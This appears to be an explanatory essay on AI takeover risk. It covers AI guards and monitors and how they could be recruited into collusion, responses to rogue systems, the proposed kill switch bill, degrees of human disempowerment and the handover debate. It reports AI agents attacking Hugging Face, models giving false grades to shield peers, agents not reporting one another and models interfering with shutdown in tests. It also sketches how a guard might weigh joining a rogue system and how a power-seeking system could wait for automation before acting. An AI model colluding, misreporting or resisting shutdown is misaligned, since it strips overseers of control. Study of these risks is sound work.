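Most of these arguments assume that people will have powerful AI systems on their side. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, states this assumption explicitly in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), where he expects people to fight a hostile AI with "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs". He also believes that any system able to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The case for AI defenders doesn't depend on that belief, but it does require the defenders to work properly and not change sides.

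The number of AI guards matters less than how different they are from one another. Suppose three guards each miss 10% of attempts. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attempt 0.1% of the time. If half of each guard's mistakes come from a weakness that all three share, they all miss it about 5% of the time. Guards from one developer, or trained on the same data, are likely to share many weaknesses. Using models from rival companies should help, although companies often copy each other's methods.

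A guard with goals of its own may also gain from joining an attempt. Suppose it values its present position at 0.2, on a scale where losing everything is 0 and controlling everything is 1. A rogue system offers it half of everything in return for help. If together they have a 30% chance of success, the offer is worth 0.15 and the guard should refuse. At 50%, the offer is worth 0.25 and the guard should accept. But if the guard thinks there is only a 60% chance that the rogue system would keep its promise, the value drops back to 0.15 and the guard should refuse.

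Distrust between AI systems protects people, and so would a reward for reporting offers to join an alliance against them. But each system that joins makes the alliance more likely to succeed, which makes joining more attractive to the next. An alliance could look hopeless until a few strong systems joined, and then grow very quickly. Copies of the same system that share a goal might not need to bargain at all.

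So far, shared training looks like the more immediate problem. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board reported the others to a person, though nobody had offered them a share of anything. The models that gave false grades to protect their peers had no deal with those peers either.

One safeguard is to use AI monitors that other AI systems would find hard to recruit. Barak and Edelman propose using AI systems with only short-term goals to monitor and control others. Such a monitor might read the record of one agent's actions, rate how suspicious they look and then keep no memory of them. Promising it a later reward would not work, because it would have no record of the promise. Checking work is also often easier than producing it, so a simpler system can sometimes supervise a more capable one. But a monitor without memory would miss an attack made up of many steps that each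 looked harmless, so people would still need a way to see the whole pattern.

AI could also help defenders before any attack by finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. If such protection worked, it would stop a misaligned system acting on its own. It would also stop a hostile government or company using an obedient superintelligence, which alignment can't do. But the goal is very demanding, because defenders would have to protect every target important enough to give an attacker lasting power.

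### Stopping a system that has already spread

If all these defences failed, copies of a rogue system might be running on many computers around the world. Commercial models already run across several data centres, as Vox points out, so shutting down one of them may not stop a system. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that a government could in principle take quickly and on its own.

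| Measure | How it might work | What it could cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear explosion high above the Earth damages electronics and power grids over a wide area | Hospitals and water supplies lose power, and other nuclear states may think they are under attack | Some computers survive, and one explosion can't reach the whole world |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread, coordinate or control distant machines | Payments, trade and much emergency communication stop | Nobody controls the whole internet, and copies can go on running inside data centres |
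| Specialised "tool AI" | Programs hunt for copies and remove them, or occupy the computers they need | The programs may damage computers that people depend on | The rogue system may adapt, and people may lose control of the tool |

None of the three is a reliable solution, according to a summary of the study in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All three involve great uncertainty and catastrophic side effects, and may be impossible to carry out. Shutting down the internet could also hurt the defenders more than the rogue system, because the defenders would have to coordinate across many countries without the internet.

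Removing most of an AI system's copies might not be enough to stop it. If a measure destroyed 99.9% of a million copies, a thousand would survive. If those doubled every day, there would be a million again in ten days. If they could double only once a month, people would have ten months to find and remove them. A measure that disrupts a system without eliminating it is therefore much more useful if people have already made it hard for the system to get new chips.

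A less destructive plan would be for the companies that own most of the world's AI chips to agree in advance how to check their machines and shut them down. Vermeer's study does not cover this plan because it is limited to measures that one government could take alone. The plan would take longer to arrange and would need several governments to cooperate, but it would not require a nuclear explosion. It would work less well against small models running on scattered computers, though those models are also less capable.

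Officials would first have to work out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. Participants found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that blamed a foreign rival might retaliate against the wrong target. Something similar happened on a small scale in July, when Hugging Face told the FBI about its break-in without knowing who or what had done it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

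If removing a system would require too much sacrifice, people might decide to live with it. Carlsmith imagines a compromise in which humans share power with misaligned systems or confine them to a limited domain. He considers this a dire position that might not last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

### What institutions did after the 2026 incidents

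Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, in steps that match the severity of the incident. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence.

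Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently large model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic spent more than five times that on computing and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter. A large company could afford the penalty for a while, although openly defying the government would have other consequences.

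Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a more basic objection, that a capable system may interfere with the switch, as some models have already done in tests. The switch would have to run on equipment that the AI system can't reach, which may be difficult in a company where AI agents do much of the engineering. It also wouldn't work on copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

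Even a perfect shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its agents, so the bill's reporting and evidence requirements might do as much good as the switch. According to Tom's Hardware, the power to order a shutdown covers deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. If it covers only those models, it might not apply to agents like the ones in July, which were running inside the company.

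At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In early 2025, 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* and had limited optimism about most of them. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But the specialists gave their answers more than a year before the July attack.

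Dario Amodei proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require leading companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block training that looked too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

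The waiting period would apply to the step in Cotra's route where hidden agents try to win over newer models. It would give evaluators time to look for hidden agents or misaligned goals, and companies could keep working with their older models in the meantime. Its effect would depend on whether evaluators could find such problems in two or three months. A law would also deal with Cappos's dilemma among American companies, since all of them would have to wait, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

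David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. This could happen if the rules were so expensive to follow that smaller rivals gave up. This risk is a good reason to exempt small developers, as the Kill Switch Act does with its revenue threshold. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

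Narayanan had raised a different concern in 2025, about defences against superintelligence in general. Many of them concentrate power in companies and governments, which he thinks makes society less resilient. He also argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes the shock more sudden if the AI spreads anyway. Outside testing concentrates power very little, but a government that could block training would gain a good deal of control over the industry, which an ambitious leader could misuse. Amodei's plan was still a proposal at the start of December.

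The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

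Outside auditors could learn a great deal, as METR did this spring, but the companies it studied were free to withdraw without announcing it. A company could similarly dismiss an auditor it had hired if the auditor found that the company had lost control of its own agents.

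## How far disempowerment could go

An AI system that got past all these defences might gain anything from a week's control of one company to permanent control of civilisation. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers only the severe end of this range, where nearly everyone permanently loses control over the course of society. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines the range by assuming that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and won't care about human flourishing, and asking what people would then lose.

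### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Power" can mean power over people, which is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, or power to do things, which is the ability to achieve goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, AI systems will seek the second kind. One person can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while the patients gain years of life. So even if AI systems become powerful, it doesn't directly follow that people would become powerless.

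Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach decides when the players train and which positions they play, but doesn't dominate them if they consent and the coach is trying to help them. A misaligned AI system would have reason to seek power over people, because it could then use their work and stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It would be acting for its own goals, so its power would probably be illegitimate.

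"Incapacitation" is the loss of the ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form relationships. Domination need not go this far. A system that paid people for their work and kept them away from a few dangerous technologies might leave daily life much as it is now. Bales is more worried about systems with broad goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a trading program has a narrow goal if it has to give advice on one share within the next minute, and a broad goal if it is always trying to get more money, with no limit on when or how. A system with a broad goal might make people work as hard as possible and treat even slight interference as a threat. It could also incapacitate people without giving them orders, by taking the land, energy and materials they need.

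"Disenfranchisement" is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Neither voters nor a human dictator would have much say. This too is more likely if AI systems have broad goals, since a system with a narrow goal has little reason to control all of civilisation. People could lose this influence and still live well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation.

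Bales's argument for domination applies only within a range of abilities that he calls the Goldilocks zone. Below that range, a system is too weak to gain power over people, and above it, a system has little reason to rule them because it can do its own work better than they can and has little to fear from them. The slow progress of robots suggests that the zone exists, since a system might be able to coerce people years before machines could replace them. Perhaps it doesn't, though, because any system able to overpower humanity could also manage without human help.

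Taking resources doesn't depend on this zone, since a system might want people's land whether or not it needed or feared them.

Bales ends with ten claims about the future that bear on how much people would lose:

- Some AI systems will pursue goals, some of those goals will be broad, people won't control the goals well enough to protect human flourishing, and the goals will make power worth seeking.
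- Some of these systems will be much better than people at the relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
- The Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than peaceful cooperation, and AI systems will gain power in ways that take it away from others.

People could lose a great deal of power even if some of these ten claims are false, and they might keep it even if all are true. But Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems. To deprive nearly everyone of a decent life, AI systems would have to want to take almost all resources and be able to do so despite human resistance. He accepts that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be, but he finds their arguments for those assumptions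 speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

Events since 2024 support some of the ten claims more than others. AI systems now outperform experts at many tasks, and people are handing them more and more work. There is much less evidence that AI systems have broad goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were highly capable, but they were trying to pass a test.

### From a lost server to extinction

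The table adds smaller losses at one end and extinction at the other. The order is rough, because people could lose all influence over civilisation and still live comfortably.

| Degree | What people lose | What AI systems must control | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local loss of control | Control of some computers, accounts or a company | Those computers, accounts or that company | Usually, as Hugging Face did in July |
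| Domination | Freedom from a power that uses them for its own ends | Something people need or fear, such as jobs, surveillance or weapons | Yes, while the systems still depend on people |
| Incapacitation | The means to build a good life | Most of the land, energy and goods that people rely on | With difficulty, because people would have few resources left |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over civilisation | Most of the economy, technology and government | Only if the systems allow it, break down or fight each other |
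| Extinction | Their lives | The means to kill everyone, including people in remote places | No |

Disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because the people who care whether humanity survives would no longer make the important decisions. But an AI system could run civilisation for centuries without having any reason to kill people.

### Why one loss need not lead to the next

If several AI systems shared power, those that cared about people might set up institutions to restrain the others. People might also keep enough power to protect themselves. In Bales's example of a divided galaxy, people could have weapons destructive enough that conquering the Earth would not be worth the risk. Humanity would have lost its influence over most of civilisation but would still govern itself until the AI systems found a defence against the weapons.

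Trade could also keep domination from becoming something worse, since power-seeking AI systems would often lose less by bargaining than by fighting, especially against people who have AI systems of their own.

Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that having many trading partners can make war more likely, because each partner matters less. If AI systems behaved similarly, people would be safer trading with one advanced system than with several that could trade with each other. This is a reason to doubt the common hope that many competing systems would protect people.

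Bales suggests that an AI system could also disempower humanity for a while, then become so capable that it no longer needed or feared people, and leave them alone. That would require the system to have modest goals. If its goals were broad, its indifference would not protect people, because in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Even modest goals might not be enough if there were very many systems, because together they could use up resources that people need.

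### What could make the loss permanent

Human dictatorships can end because rulers die, their heirs fight, or soldiers refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even history's worst regimes relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI systems in power might have none of these weaknesses.

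A small yearly chance of recovery adds up over time. If people had a 2% chance of regaining control each year, they would have about an 87% chance of doing so within a century. With a yearly chance of 0.02%, that would fall to about 2%. A loss of control could therefore be permanent in practice if AI systems could keep the yearly chance very low.

Copying would help them do this. A system with many copies doesn't die of old age, and destroying one copy leaves the others running. But if the copies are identical, a single flaw could disable all of them. They would also still need working chips and electricity.

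Stable goals would also help disempowerment last. Human societies change partly because each generation wants different things from the one before. Bostrom expects AI systems to protect their goals from change, and a system that did so could pursue the same goals for centuries. But AI systems might not protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require them to, and present models can behave very differently after a small change to their instructions.

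If AI systems also controlled the development of their successors, they could try to pass on their goals and keep people out of the process. They might fail to pass on their goals, because aligning a more capable successor would be as hard for them as aligning them was for people. In that case, another misaligned AI system would replace them, and people would still not be in charge.

People's dependence on machines may be the hardest obstacle to recovery. If machines did all the work for a generation, there might be nobody left who could run a power station or a hospital without them, and switching them off could leave people hungry and cold. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning such skills even before machines take over the work, because training for a job that is about to disappear seems pointless. Societies could prevent much of this by keeping some people in practice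 and maintaining equipment that works without AI. But these measures would be easy to cut, because they would cost money every year and help only if something went wrong.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could become dependent on AI without any system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these institutions need people. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control over them, but their need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will be under pressure to use it, because those that refuse may lose out to competitors. Institutions could then stop serving people, even if nobody planned it and every AI system did what its owner asked.

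People might lose economic influence without becoming poorer. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If it grows to 1,000 units and workers' share falls to 6%, they still receive 60 units, but companies have much less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, the same wages would buy only a tenth as much of either. People who could no longer afford basic necessities would have suffered absolute disempowerment, even though the economy had grown.

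Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Strong institutions can survive this kind of wealth, as they have in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs human police officers, teachers and soldiers, unlike a fully automated state.

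Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems create and spread most ideas, an ideology could thrive while its human followers suffered.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that government protection, such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would not solve the problem, because people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. They know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they think aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough.

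Their argument depends heavily on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. Workers have kept roughly the same share of American income through a century of automation. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots also apply, since an economy that needs millions of human workers has to keep them reasonably content. People could also own AI systems and use them to defend their interests. But the history of automation is weaker evidence if machines can also do the new jobs that automation creates.

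A takeover requires a system that seeks power and can hide its plan, and people who discover the plan can try to stop it. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a plan nor secrecy. It would probably give people more time to change course, but no single deadline for doing so. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) discusses how people would know that they were losing their ability to shape the future. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

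A power-seeking system could take advantage of gradual disempowerment by doing its job well and waiting. Every company or ministry that replaced its staff with AI would remove people who might have refused an order or noticed something wrong. The system could speed this up by recommending more automation, which would often be good advice. By the time it acted against people, it might already be running the power grid, the tax office and much of the army. A takeover attempt that had no chance when people did this work could then be easy. So gradual disempowerment, besides being a danger in itself, makes a takeover more likely to succeed.

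### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever choose to give up control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The report, published by Axios on 25 November, relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It also cited Dario Amodei's remarks that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

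The argument for handing decisions over to AI starts with examples such as driving. If self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers causes avoidable deaths. The same reasoning could apply to medicine or disaster prevention. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, whereas people who hand over the government of their country might no longer choose its goals.

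Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that greater speed or safety would not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

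Other leaders rejected the idea too. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praised human control without substantially changing what they were building.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take over running society whether they like it or not. He calls this a "silent consensus" and wants people to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

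On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is more specific than most statements in the dispute, because a company that followed it would at some point have to hold back a more capable system. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any company has a workable alternative to a handover. He thinks the other proposals are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that he considers at least as good is not to build superintelligence.

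Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain. People could lose control of a country without putting AI in charge of it, by delegating the budget forecasts, then the drafting of laws, then the checks on both, with a good reason each time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters can't easily decide to take work back from a system if they can't tell what it is doing.

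### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith thinks it would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe if misaligned systems took power permanently and against people's intentions. The future would depend on goals that nobody had chosen, and he sees little reason to expect those goals to produce a world that people would value. He allows a small chance that they would, since a system's values might turn out to be good even though its developers had not intended them, or it might create something worthwhile without human involvement.

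Losing power is not always bad, though. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a country is very different from a democracy losing it. He also considers a society where AI systems outnumber people and have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It might be fair for such systems to have most of the influence. But he points out that this would not make it a good idea to create them, which is the decision people face now.

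Some people would go further and give up control willingly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Such a system might prevent wars, cure diseases and govern more fairly than any human has, but most people have never consented to such a future. Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what democracy would mean afterwards.

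Suppose rule by a benevolent AI would be worth 1, continued human control 0.8 and rule by a misaligned AI 0. Handing over control would then be worthwhile only if people were more than 80% sure that the AI was benevolent. It would be hard to tell, because a misaligned AI that wanted power would have reason to seem benevolent until it gained control. And if people can wait, they can gather more evidence and still hand over control later, whereas they may never be able to take it back. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake would want even more certainty, or would refuse altogether.

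These objections are much weaker against sharing power with AI in ways people can reverse. A city could let AI run its traffic lights, or a court could let it draft routine rulings, as long as people could still do the work themselves and had a real chance of noticing when something went wrong.

### Estimates of extinction

In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He spoke after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and describes the 10% as the chance without proper safeguards. The estimate is therefore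 conditional on poor safeguards and is not an overall forecast.

If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith's original 5%, which covered the period to 2070 and included futures in which people lose power but survive. Teslo says many people in San Francisco also put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher.

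They are personal judgements, however, and people who talk to each other every day don't reach such judgements independently. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how these models behave, so his judgement is good evidence about whether they might seek power. It is weaker evidence about whether they could kill everyone, since that also depends on how governments would respond and on the physical obstacles that RAND studied.
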